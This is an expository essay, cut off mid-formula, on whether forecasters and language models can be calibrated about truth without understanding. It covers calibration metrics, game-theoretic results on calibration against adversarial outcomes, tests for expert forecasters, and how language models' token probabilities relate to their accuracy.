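# Can a System Be Calibrated About Truth Without Understanding?

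## What do "calibrated" and "understanding" mean?

A forecaster is calibrated when about 70% of the claims it rates 70% likely to be true turn out true, and the same holds at every other probability it uses. The idea comes from meteorology, where forecasters as early as 1920 were comparing their stated chances of rain with how often it rained. Researchers in statistics and machine learning adopted it, and it is now applied to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People ask these programs questions whose answers they cannot easily check, so a reliable probability for each answer would be useful.

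A good match between confidence and accuracy also looks like a sign of understanding. A doctor who is right nine times in ten when "90% sure" seems to know medicine, and to know roughly the limits of that knowledge. Many researchers deny that a language model understands anything in that way, but anyone with access to a model's probabilities can check them against the facts. Whether a good match requires understanding the claims depends a good deal on what "calibrated" and "understanding" mean, and people use both words loosely.

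### Measuring calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give a compact definition for a system that answers questions and attaches a confidence to each answer:

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

The vertical bar means "given that". If a system gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 of them should be correct. A single answer can't confirm or refute this. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) introduces the subject with a passage from the website of the Met Office, Britain's weather service, which once explained that a dry day does not make an 80% forecast of rain wrong. Judging such forecasts requires checking whether it rains on about 80% of the many days that get one.

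The formula is hard to apply directly because confidence can take any value between 0 and 1, and a system may use the value 0.8137 exactly once. Researchers therefore sort the answers into bins, such as ten bins of width 0.1, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers there. A reliability diagram plots average confidence on the horizontal axis and the share correct on the vertical axis. A calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal, and a point below it shows that the system was overconfident in that range. Silva Filho and colleagues draw such a diagram from a table of 123 rain forecasts published in 1920. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts (53%) in the 40–49% bin, so that point sits a little above the diagonal, which means the forecaster had put the chance of rain slightly too low.

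Expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number. Take the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each bin, then average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of cases in it:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin ÷ all cases) × |share correct − average confidence|.

Silva Filho and colleagues work through a toy set of 30 cases, in which a program gives the probability that each case belongs to a certain class:

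| Probabilities in the bin | Cases | Average probability | Share in the class | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 11 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 7 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 3 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 7 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 2 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

The weighted average is (11 × 0.08 + 7 × 0.08 + 3 × 0.24 + 7 × 0.48 + 2 × 0.05) ÷ 30, or about 0.187. More than half of that comes from the seven cases between 0.7 and 0.8, only two of which belonged to the class.

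Calibration is different from accuracy. Guo and colleagues compared a small image classifier designed in 1998 with a 110-layer network on the same pictures. The large network was right more often, but its confidence was much higher than its accuracy, while the older classifier's confidence nearly matched its accuracy.

### Three calibrated forecasters

Suppose a model answers 100 science questions and gets 90 right, then answers 100 history questions and gets 40 right. Three forecasters each estimate the chance that each of the 200 answers is correct.

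- Forecaster A says 65% every time.
- Forecaster B says 90% for every science answer and 40% for every history answer.
- Forecaster C is certain about each answer and always right: 100% for the 130 correct ones, 0% for the 70 wrong ones.

All three are calibrated. A rates every answer at 65%, and 130 of the 200 answers (65%) are correct. B's two confidence levels exactly match the accuracy in the two subjects. Everything C rates at 100% is correct, and everything it rates at 0% is incorrect. Each has an ECE of zero, but their advice is not equally useful.

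A lacks discrimination, the power of a confidence score to separate correct answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC ("area under the receiver operating characteristic curve"), the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 on average. In the example there are 130 × 70 = 9,100 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. A gives both answers the same score in every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5. B scores the correct answer higher in the 90 × 60 = 5,400 pairs that match a correct science answer with a wrong history answer. In 90 × 10 + 40 × 60 = 3,300 pairs, both answers come from the same subject and so tie. In the remaining 400 pairs, a wrong science answer scores higher than a correct history answer. B's AUROC is therefore (5,400 + 1,650) ÷ 9,100, or about 0.77, and C's is 1.

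AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every number B gives were halved, its AUROC would stay at 0.77, but B would then be badly calibrated. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) uses AUROC for this reason, since the confidence figures that language models write out are often on the wrong scale but may still rank the answers well. For example, *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports that Microsoft-Decision-1 had an AUROC of 0.811 and an ECE of 0.331 on rheumatology questions. Its confidence figures ranked the answers usefully but were far too high.

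The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

- A: 130 answers miss by 0.35 and 70 miss by 0.65, so (130 × 0.1225 + 70 × 0.4225) ÷ 200 = 45.5 ÷ 200 = 0.2275.
- B: the science answers add 90 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.81 = 9, the history answers add 40 × 0.36 + 60 × 0.16 = 24, and 33 ÷ 200 = 0.165.
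- C never misses, and scores 0.

A lower Brier score is better. Brier's original 1950 formula, which some authors still use, also counts the error on the opposite outcome, so it doubles all these figures. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probability. If an answer has a 40% chance of being correct, the expected score is 0.24 for reporting 0.4 and 0.49 for reporting 0.9.

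Why A scores worse than B, when neither has made a calibration error, becomes clear once the score is in two parts. Group the answers by the forecast they received. Within a group, the squared error consists of the squared distance between the forecast and the group's actual share of correct answers, plus the spread of the outcomes around that share. *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) writes the sum over groups in this form:

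Brier = Σ (group size ÷ N) × (forecast − share correct)² + Σ (group size ÷ N) × share correct × (1 − share correct).

N is the number of answers. The first sum is the calibration part, which is zero for A, B and C. The second is the refinement part, which shrinks as each group gets closer to all correct or all wrong. B's refinement part is ½ × 0.9 × 0.1 + ½ × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.045 + 0.12 = 0.165, which is B's whole score. A has one group, so its refinement part is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. This is an instance of the rule in *PredictaBoard* (2025) that always predicting the overall share q gives a score of q(1 − q). The split has been known for the Brier score since the 1960s, and *Proper Calibeating* (2026) proves a version for every proper scoring rule.

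*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) explains the two parts of the Brier score by picturing a forecaster who sorts cases into boxes and writes a probability on each box. Calibration measures whether the probabilities are right, and refinement measures how well the cases are sorted. If only 40% of the cases in the "70%" box came true, the forecaster can fix the label afterwards by changing 70 to 40, but relabelling can't separate cases that share a box. Foster and Hart therefore see expertise in the sorting and would test experts by the Brier score, especially since a 1998 theorem shows that a forecaster can achieve calibration by itself whatever happens.

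A fourth forecaster, D, shows that good sorting can make up for poor calibration in the Brier score. D sorts questions the same way as B but says 100% for science and 60% for history. D is miscalibrated, with an ECE of ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.15. D's Brier score is 0.165 for refinement plus ½ × 0.01 + ½ × 0.04 = 0.025 for calibration, a total of 0.19, which is still better than A's.

| Forecaster | ECE | AUROC | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score |
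|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 65% | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.2275 |
| B: 90% or 40%, by subject | 0 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.165 | 0.165 |
| C: certain and right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D: 100% or 60%, by subject | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.025 | 0.165 | 0.19 |

This can go wrong in practice too. In *Calibration in Context*, Resin (2026) re-examined a popular repair method that replaces each probability with the frequency observed in its bin. The repair was applied separately to each category for seven image classifiers on a standard set of pictures in 100 categories. The measured calibration error fell by more than 90%, but the Brier score more than doubled, and the share of pictures classified correctly dropped from 77.5% to 48.3%. Part of the problem was that the calibration error was also measured one category at a time, which is a lenient test. A stricter measure that takes all the probabilities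 together does detect much of the damage.

ECE has its own weakness, because its value depends on the choice of bins. A forecaster who reverses B's numbers, giving 40% for science and 90% for history, has an ECE of 0.5 with ten bins, which is very poor. With one bin, the same forecaster's ECE is zero, because the average confidence and the share correct are both 65%.

Whether a forecaster is calibrated also depends on the set of questions. If the mix changes to 150 science and 50 history questions, and accuracy within each subject stays the same, the model gets 155 of 200 right, or 77.5%. B is still calibrated, but A is not, because its confidence is still 65%.

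### Where a language model's probabilities come from

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple arithmetic units whose connection strengths its developers tune on data. Millière and Buckner (2026) describe how it produces text in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token on the list comes next. After "To be or not to", the token "be" should get most of the probability. The surrounding program then picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, so a 200-token answer takes 200 runs.

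The number attached to each candidate is its token probability. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so two tokens at 0.9 and 0.8 make an answer with probability 0.72. Researchers often work with the logarithm of the token probability, called the logprob, because adding logprobs is easier than multiplying many small numbers.

The model passes text through many layers of computation before it outputs probabilities. It turns each token into a list of numbers, and every layer revises that list by mixing in information from other tokens. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", for example, the list for "it" can come to include information about the class. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. Anyone with access to the model's inner workings can record a hidden state, or alter it and see how the output changes.

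Developers build a chatbot in two stages. They first train a network to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, often trillions of words. The resulting base model continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions, and may respond to one with a list of further questions. Developers then turn it into a post-trained model by training it further on example conversations, human rankings of its responses, or tasks that reward correct solutions. The difference between the stages matters for calibration. Next-token training penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token, which is a proper scoring rule. Rewarding whole responses that people like, or that reach the correct result, need not be a proper scoring rule.

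A language model's token probabilities concern which word comes next. To get a confidence score for an answer, researchers may offer the model labelled options and read off the probability of the chosen letter, ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree, look for a pattern in the hidden states, or have the model state its confidence in its reply, such as "80% sure". None of these scores is, on its face, a probability that a claim is true. Token probabilities are also split among different wordings of the same claim, since "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The French capital" may all express one answer. Millière and Buckner relay an argument by the philosophers Keeling and Street that degrees of belief in propositions can't be reliably derived from token probabilities. Researchers can check calibration without settling that argument, because they only need to compare the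 scores, whatever they represent, with the share of answers that are correct.

### Three things "understanding" may mean

Suppose a system rates the claim that the Moon's gravity causes the tides as 95% likely to be true. Saying that the system understands this claim could mean at least three things.

One is semantic understanding, which means that the system has states that are about the things the words refer to, here the Moon, gravity and the sea. The classic worry is that a system with only text never acquires such states. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains this worry with Stevan Harnad's comparison to someone who knows no Chinese and tries to learn it from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where each word leads only to more Chinese words. The field is split on whether language models are in that position. According to Millière and Buckner, philosophers who want to make the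 question testable commonly require that an internal state carry information about the thing in question and that the system use that information in what it does.

A concept of truth is the ability to represent a claim as something that could be true or false, and so to treat one's own view of the tides as possibly mistaken. This differs from merely being mistaken. Millière and Buckner discuss a frog whose brain state for "fly" sometimes fires at a bee. On many theories that state is in error because its function is to detect flies, whether or not the frog has any idea of error. A confidence score raises the same issue more sharply, since "95% likely to be true" is the researcher's description of the number. That description doesn't establish whether anything in the system corresponds to the words "to be true".

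The third is explanatory understanding, a grasp of why a claim is true that carries over to related claims. A person can know from a reliable source that the Moon causes the tides and still have no idea how. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) uses this example, following the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, to distinguish knowledge from understanding. Someone who understands the tides can say what would happen if the Moon were heavier or further away. Car mechanics who understand engines can make sense of one they have never seen and tell which other parts a change in one part will affect. Some philosophers doubt that this requires any mental ability beyond those needed for ordinary knowledge, but they do not dispute that a mechanic can do it and that a person who has memorised the manual may not be able to.

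*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) divides understanding differently, into three levels based on what happens inside the model. At the lowest level, the model has one internal feature for a thing under all its descriptions, so that "the colored bridge in SF" and a photograph both activate a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. At the second, it connects such features into facts and keeps track of changes in them. At the highest, it has replaced many memorised facts with a compact rule that generates them. Beckmann and Queloz propose these levels in response to a deflationary view on which a model only tallies which words follow which. The two lower levels roughly correspond to semantic understanding, and the highest is close to explanatory understanding. A concept of truth has no level of its own, which limits the scheme's use here,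 because one would most expect to need that concept when assigning a probability that something is true.

### What calibration requires and what models do

"Can a system be calibrated without understanding?" combines two questions, one about logic and one about existing machines. The logical question is whether calibration requires understanding, in any of the three senses. A single calibrated forecaster that lacks the relevant kind of understanding, however contrived, would show that it does not. Establishing the requirement would take a proof that no such forecaster is possible.

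For machines, the question is how the language models people use come by whatever calibration they have. A pupil could pass a multiplication test by memorising the table, but that doesn't tell us how any particular pupil passed. Finding out how a model does it takes experiments, such as rewording the questions, moving to unfamiliar subjects, or altering the model's hidden states to see how its confidence responds. But Millière and Buckner warn that a model may succeed at a task by relying on shallow regularities in the data, or fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

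Both questions also need a standard, because forecasters A, B and C all count as "calibrated". A system needs one number to match A, the model's overall accuracy. It needs two numbers to match B, and a way to tell science from history. To match C, it must tell every right answer from every wrong one, which includes picking out the 10 wrong science answers from the 90 right ones.

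## Can a forecaster who knows nothing be calibrated?

Forecaster A gave every answer a confidence of 65%. To be calibrated, A only had to know in advance that the model would get 65% of its answers right, but someone who knows nothing about a subject doesn't have that number. In the 1990s Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra studied the harder case of a forecaster who starts with no information and sees the outcomes one at a time. They proved that this forecaster can be calibrated whatever the outcomes turn out to be, as long as the forecasts are partly random.

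### The forecasting game

In the usual example, a forecaster announces a probability of rain each day, and an opponent decides whether it rains. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, calls this opponent the rainmaker. Neither sees the other's choice for the day until both have chosen. Both remember all the earlier forecasts and weather, and the forecaster knows nothing else about the weather.

The rainmaker is hypothetical, and is included to make the guarantee as strong as possible. A method that works against a hostile opponent also works in any real climate, including one that changes halfway through.

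To score the forecaster after T days, group the days by forecast. For each forecast p, let n(p) be the number of days that received it and m(p) the number of those days with rain. Then

calibration error = Σ |m(p) − p × n(p)| ÷ T.

This is the ECE with a separate bin for every distinct forecast. A forecast of 30% on each of 40 days implies 12 rainy days. If 16 were rainy, that group adds 4 to the sum. The forecaster is calibrated if the error shrinks towards zero as the number of days grows.

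An obvious method is to use the frequency of rain so far as each day's forecast. This works in a steady climate but can fail when the weather changes. Suppose 100 rainy days are followed by 100 dry days. The forecast is still 67% on day 150 and just over 50% on day 200. All the forecasts in the second half are therefore above 50% while no rain falls, and the calibration error over the 200 days is about 0.35.

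### Why a predictable forecaster loses

No fixed forecasting rule, however clever, solves the problem, because the rainmaker can work out today's forecast from the record and make it rain exactly when that forecast is below 50%. Forecasts of 30% and 45% would be followed by rain, and forecasts of 60% and 80% by dry days. Forecasts below 50% are therefore always more than 50 points too low, and all others are at least 50 points too high, so the calibration error can never fall below 0.5.

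Oakes (1985) and the statistician A. P. Dawid, in a comment on Oakes's paper, showed that this rainmaker can make any fixed forecasting rule miscalibrated. The argument doesn't depend on how much the forecaster knows about weather, so an excellent meteorologist who forecasts by a fixed rule would do as badly against the rainmaker as anyone else.

This can happen in practice when someone else controls the event. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (Foster and Hart, 2018) considers an agent who sees the forecast before acting. For example, if a newspaper publishes the probability that a company will raise its prices, the company can read the figure and do the opposite.

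### Randomising

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that the forecaster can win by randomising. On a given day the forecaster might toss a coin and announce 30% if it lands heads and 60% if it lands tails. The rainmaker may know the method, the odds and the result of every earlier toss, but not today's. They showed that for any margin of error, however small, the forecaster has a randomised method whose calibration error almost certainly ends up within that margin, for every possible sequence of weather. The uncertainty comes only from the forecaster's own coin tosses, so the theorem requires no assumption about the weather. According to Hart, several journals rejected the paper, saying the result "cannot be true", and it was published seven years after the technical report.

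Foster and Hart's method of "forecast hedging" helps show why randomness works. Suppose the forecaster uses only multiples of 10% and keeps a running balance for each one, equal to the number of rainy days when it was the forecast minus the number it predicted. Say the balance is +3 for 40%, which has been too low, and −2 for 50%, which has been too high. The forecaster now announces 40% with probability 0.4 and 50% with probability 0.6, so the weighted balances cancel, because 0.4 × 3 equals 0.6 × 2.

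If it rains, announcing 40% moves that forecast's balance away from zero, while announcing 50% moves that forecast's balance toward zero. If it stays dry, the effects are reversed. The odds cancel the rainmaker's advantage almost exactly. The sum of the two squared balances is 9 + 4 = 13 before the day begins, and its expected value afterwards is 13.53 with rain and 13.45 without. That growth is slow enough to keep the average error small over a long period, provided the forecasts are finely spaced. The forecaster can always find two neighbouring forecasts like these, or one whose balance is zero, because a forecast of 0% can never be too high and a forecast of 100% can never be too low.

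Nothing in this procedure concerns rain. The same arithmetic would work for elections, or for whether a chatbot's next answer is correct.

### Hart's minimax proof

Hart found a short proof of the theorem in 1995. It begins by making the game finite. The game lasts T days, and the forecaster may use only N evenly spaced forecasts, such as 5%, 15% and so on up to 95% when N is 10. Each player then has a finite number of complete plans, each of which fixes what to do after every possible history. Even if plans take account of past weather alone, a forecaster with ten possible forecasts and ten days has 10^1,023 of them, by the formula in *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011).

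Suppose the forecaster knows the rainmaker's strategy, including any probabilities it uses. The forecaster can then easily give a good reply by working out the chance of rain each day under that strategy and announcing the nearest permitted forecast. If the chance is 62%, the forecaster announces 65%.

This reply has two sources of error, rounding and luck. Rounding moves the forecast by at most 1/(2N), or five points when N is 10. Luck matters because the number of rainy days varies even when the chance of rain is known. Over n days, it typically differs from the expected number by at most ½√n. The total over all N forecasts is largest when each forecast gets an equal share of the days, T/N, which makes it N × ½√(T/N) = ½√(NT). Dividing by T gives an average of ½√(N/T), which is 1/(2N) when T = N³. Together, rounding and luck give an expected error of at most 1/N after N³ days. With ten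 forecasts, 1,000 days are enough for an error of 0.1. With a hundred, this bound reaches 0.01 after a million days, or about 2,700 years.

So far we know that each of the rainmaker's strategies has a good reply, but a forecaster who knows nothing needs a single strategy that works against all of them. Ordinary logic doesn't let us infer that such a strategy exists, just as, in Hart's example, every child has a mother but no one is the mother of all children.

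The minimax theorem makes this possible here. John von Neumann proved it in 1928 for two-player games with a finite number of plans in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins if the coins match. The first player can always win if they know what the second will show, but neither heads nor tails wins against both. If both players may randomise, the first can guarantee winning half the time by tossing the coin. If the second player announces a fair toss, the first can't win more often than that. Von Neumann proved that in all such games, a player who chooses the best odds in advance can guarantee as much as one who replies to the opponent's best odds.

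In the weather game, the theorem guarantees the forecaster a single randomised strategy whose expected error is at most 1/N after N³ days against any rainmaker. One step of the proof assumes that the forecaster knows the rainmaker's strategy, but the forecaster doesn't need to know it in the actual game. The proof shows that a suitable strategy exists but doesn't provide a usable procedure, so explicit methods such as hedging are also important.

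### How long it takes

In Hart's proof, the average error shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/3), so the total error, before dividing by T, grows in proportion to T^(2/3). Nobody improved on that rate for more than two decades. The total error can't grow more slowly than √T, because a rainmaker who tosses a fair coin produces that much error by chance.

*Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (Dagan, Golowich and colleagues, 2024) proved that a forecaster can do slightly better than T^(2/3), but not by how much. The proof again showed only that such a forecaster exists, and *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) turned it into a procedure that a computer can run in a reasonable time. The best explicit rate, roughly T^0.6629, comes from *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026). Dagan,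 Golowich and colleagues also proved that no forecaster can guarantee better than about T^0.544. Leaving out constant factors, the average error after a million days would be 0.0100 at T^(2/3), 0.0095 at T^0.6629 and 0.0018 at T^0.544. A forecaster who knows nothing can therefore be well calibrated, but may take a very long time to become so.

With more than two possible outcomes, the number of days that earlier methods needed grew exponentially with the number of outcomes. *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time* (Peng, 2025) gives a method for which the number of days grows only as a power of the number of outcomes, although the power rises steeply as the permitted error gets smaller. Each day the forecaster picks at random from a collection of simpler forecasters, each of which forecasts the outcome frequencies from some recent period. Repeating past frequencies failed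 above when the climate changed, but it works here because the periods have many different lengths and the rainmaker doesn't know which one the forecaster will use.

A slightly more lenient standard removes the need for randomness. Ordinary calibration judges forecasts of 29.99% and 30.01% separately. Suppose it rains on 80 of the 100 days with a forecast of 29.99% and on 10 of the 200 days with a forecast of 30.01%. The forecaster is badly calibrated on each group, but overall it rains on 90 of 300 days, exactly 30%. Foster and Hart therefore judge nearby forecasts together, a standard they call smooth calibration, and prove that a fixed rule can meet it against any opponent. Against the rainmaker who makes it rain when the forecast is below 50%, the forecaster can alternate between 50.01% and 49.99%. Dry and rainy days then alternate too, so half of all days are rainy. *A Matching Lower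 Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) settled that the best possible total error for smooth calibration grows as √T.

### Can a stricter test expose the ignorant?

One might reply that calibration is too crude a test, and that a tester should look for patterns the forecaster missed. Foster and Vohra give the example of weather that repeats two dry days and two rainy days forever. A constant forecast of 50% is calibrated overall, and also on odd days and even days separately. But a tester who looks only at days that follow two dry days will find rain on every one.

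Testers can demand calibration on each of many such selections of days. Lehrer (2001), in *Any Inspection is Manipulable*, proved that a forecaster who knows nothing can satisfy all of them at once, provided the selections can be put in a numbered list, even an infinite one. The list can include every selection rule that a computer could carry out, but then no computer could carry out the forecasting method. Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra extended the result in 2003 to selections that also depend on the forecast, such as the even days on which the forecaster said less than 50%.

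Sandroni proved that a forecaster who knows nothing can probably pass any test with two reasonable properties. The test must end after a finite number of days, and it must be unlikely to fail a forecaster who reports the true probabilities. The proof resembles Hart's. If the rainmaker announced the odds of rain, the forecaster could repeat them and would probably pass, because of the second property. The minimax theorem then implies that a single randomised strategy is likely to pass against every rainmaker. Keeping the test secret doesn't prevent this if the forecaster knows the range of possible tests, because a random choice among tests with these two properties is itself a test with both.

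Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A Nonmanipulable Test*, call a test manipulable if someone without knowledge can be confident of passing it whatever happens, and they construct a test that is not manipulable. Before the first day, the expert must submit a theory that gives the probability of rain after every possible history, including those that never occur. Calibration tests use only the forecasts made along the history that actually occurs.

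Alice has a fixed list of weather sequences. For each one, she finds a day late enough that Bob's theory gives only a tiny probability to weather that matches the sequence up to that day and then departs from it. She makes these probabilities so small that their sum is also small. She rejects the theory if, however small she makes them, the actual weather departs from some listed sequence in this way. A true theory passes with probability one, because it makes such weather practically impossible. But whatever odds Bob uses to pick a theory at random, he is certain to fail on some weather sequences.

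The test gives only limited protection against uninformed forecasters. Olszewski and Sandroni acknowledge that if the weather comes from one of a finite number of known processes, an uninformed forecaster can pick theories so that he will almost certainly pass. Foster and Vohra note that a related test, which rejects bad theories after a finite time, can take extremely long to do so.

A tester can also catch Bob by exploiting limits on computing. Foster and Vohra describe a test by Lance Fortnow and Vohra in which the sequence of outcomes spells out a large number followed by its factors. The tester fails any forecaster who doesn't give a high probability to the correct factors when they appear. To pass without knowledge, a forecaster would have to factor large numbers, which researchers believe no efficient method can do. The earlier theorems put no limit on the forecaster's computing power,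 and some of the ways they allow an ignorant forecaster to pass would be impossible for a real machine.

All these tests treat an expert as someone who already knows the right probabilities. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026), in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, define expertise as the ability to find out more, and test for it with a contract. The forecaster receives a payment, names the outcome he thinks least likely, and pays a penalty if it happens. Suppose the payment is 45, the penalty is 100, and he thinks two outcomes are equally likely. If he can't learn more, he expects to lose 5 and should refuse. In one of the paper's examples, an expert can run a pilot study that lowers the chance of paying the penalty from 1/2 to 3/8. The expert then expects to gain 7.5 before paying for the study, and should accept if it costs less than that. A charlatan, who can't learn more, will still accept if he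 feels sure that one outcome won't happen, and Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract acceptable to every expert can keep out all charlatans.

### Expecting to be calibrated

Forecasters in these theorems need not believe the probabilities they announce. Statisticians had earlier asked about forecasters who do, particularly the coherent Bayesian, who assigns consistent probabilities to all possible futures and updates them as outcomes arrive. Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that such a person must expect to be well calibrated. Under the Bayesian's own probabilities, the expected difference between each day's outcome and the forecast is zero, so the errors should cancel in the long run.

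Coherence makes a forecaster completely certain of being calibrated but doesn't guarantee that they will be, and Dawid saw this certainty as a problem for the theory of coherence. A Bayesian who is convinced that every day has an independent 30% chance of rain will go on forecasting 30% forever, even after moving to a place where it rains on 80% of days. Before moving, they gave zero probability to their forecasts being this far off in the long run.

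*Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (Belot 2013) sharpened the complaint by imagining two players who build an endless weather record, taking turns to add a stretch of days of any length. One wants a given forecaster to be calibrated, and the other wants to spoil the record. On each turn, the spoiler makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%, and continues until the average error is at least 25 points on either the low-forecast days or the high-forecast days. A long enough stretch will achieve this however good the record was before, and the spoiler can repeat it on every turn, so the forecaster never becomes calibrated. This winning strategy means that the sequences on which the forecaster is calibrated are rare in the topological sense. A Bayesian is therefore certain of being calibrated, even though forecasters typically fail to be.

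How worrying this is depends on whether sequences that are "typical" in the topologist's sense are also likely to occur. By the same reasoning, a typical endless record of coin tosses has no stable frequency of heads, since a spoiler could keep adding ever longer runs of heads and tails in turn, but people who toss fair coins do not expect that. Belot's result is also compatible with Foster and Vohra's theorem. Any fixed forecasting rule fails on typical sequences, but for any one sequence, a well-designed random choice among rules will almost certainly pick one that works.

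### Recalibration after the fact

In ordinary practice, a much simpler method can produce calibration without understanding. A forecaster can sort past cases into groups by any score, then report each group's past accuracy as the confidence for new cases in that group. The score need not be a probability or have any sensible connection with the subject.

Suppose someone wants a confidence figure for a chatbot's answers and has a record of 200, of which 130 were correct. They can't judge the answers, so they sort them by the number of words in each question.

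| Words in question | Past answers | Correct | Confidence reported | New answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 100 | 72 | 72% | 100 | 70 |
| 11 to 20 | 60 | 36 | 60% | 60 | 39 |
| Over 20 | 40 | 22 | 55% | 40 | 20 |

On the past answers, the ECE is zero by construction. On the next 200, the gaps are 2, 5 and 5 points, so the ECE is (100 × 0.02 + 60 × 0.05 + 40 × 0.05) ÷ 200 = 0.035. Many published systems have a higher ECE, even though this one only counts words. But it discriminates poorly between correct and incorrect answers. On the past answers, its AUROC is 0.58, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and its Brier score is 0.222, compared with 0.2275 for saying 65% every time.

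The same repair can produce an excellent forecaster if the original score sorts the cases well. In Foster and Hart's example, rainy and dry days alternate, and a forecaster says 80% before each rainy day and 40% before each dry one. Replacing 80% with 100% and 40% with 0% makes the forecasts perfect.

Recalibration also relies on new cases resembling the old ones. If the chatbot's users start asking harder questions, the table will be out of date, and its owner won't know until new results come in. Foster and Hart deal with this by replacing each forecast with the average outcome so far on days when the original forecaster gave the same number. They prove that, on any sequence of outcomes, the new forecasts' long-run Brier score is at least as good as the original forecaster's with the calibration error removed. Adding randomisation guarantees that the new forecasts are calibrated as well.

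### What the forecaster still needs

Plain calibration is therefore logically possible without understanding. The hedging forecaster needs no state about rain, no grasp of why it rains, and no idea that a forecast could be true or false. But someone has to tell the forecaster each day whether it rained, and all the methods need this kind of feedback.

A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather depends on feedback to stay calibrated. A forecaster who never learns the outcomes will make the same forecasts, apart from random variation in its own choices, whether it rains every day or never. If the forecasts average 70%, the calibration error is 0.3 when it always rains and 0.7 when it never does. The two errors always add up to 1, so the expected error must be at least 0.5 in one of these climates. When the forecasts are about whether claims are true, a forecaster who knows nothing about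 the claims can be calibrated only because someone or something else can check them and provide the feedback.

Lack of feedback also affects people who reason perfectly well. In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) found that a coherent Bayesian who learns each outcome before making the next forecast always expects to be calibrated, but that without feedback this holds only under further conditions. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be biased to land heads 90% of the time or 10% of the time. Someone who sees the results soon learns which bias it has, but someone who doesn't must keep saying 50%, knowing that the true frequency will be 40 points higher or lower.

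Feedback doesn't make the forecasts informative. Foster and Vohra point out that a constant forecast of 50% is calibrated when dry and rainy days alternate. But like forecaster A's 65%, it doesn't distinguish one case from another.

The guarantee also concerns averages over the whole record, so errors at one time can offset errors at another. If a forecaster says 30% on 100 days and it rains on exactly 30 of them, the forecasts are calibrated even if all the rain fell in the first 30 days, when anyone relying on them would have been misled. Foster and Vohra contrast this with a much stronger property called merging, in which the forecaster's probabilities for the future approach the true ones. Merging would give the forecaster reason to trust the next forecast as well as a good past record, but no method can guarantee it to someone who starts out knowing nothing.

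## Why do a language model's token probabilities match its accuracy?

To become calibrated, a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather needs someone to report each day's outcome. A language model gets similar feedback during training. Each time it predicts a token, the training program adjusts the network to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. The adjustments stop when training ends, so any calibration on later questions has to carry over from the training text.

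The match between probability and accuracy is easiest to study with answers that fit in one token, such as A, B, C and D, or True and False. Researchers give the model a question with its options and read off the probability of each label as the next token. Other tokens usually receive some of the probability too, so researchers often rescale the labels' probabilities to add up to 100%.

### Logarithmic loss

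The penalty for each prediction is called the logarithmic loss:

loss = −ln(probability given to the token that came next).

Here ln is the natural logarithm, so the loss is measured in nats. The loss is 0.105 nats if the model gave the right token a probability of 90%, 0.693 if it gave 50%, and 4.605 if it gave 1%.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 70% to its answer on each of a group of True/False questions but is right on only 60% of them. The table compares its mean loss at 70% with the mean loss it would have at two other probabilities.

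| Probability given to the answer | Loss when right | Loss when wrong | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.357 | 1.204 | 0.6 × 0.357 + 0.4 × 1.204 = 0.696 |
| 60% | 0.511 | 0.916 | 0.6 × 0.511 + 0.4 × 0.916 = 0.673 |
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

Lowering the forecast to 60% reduces the loss, and lowering it further raises the loss again. In general, if the answer is right with frequency p and the model gives it probability q, the mean loss is

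L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q),

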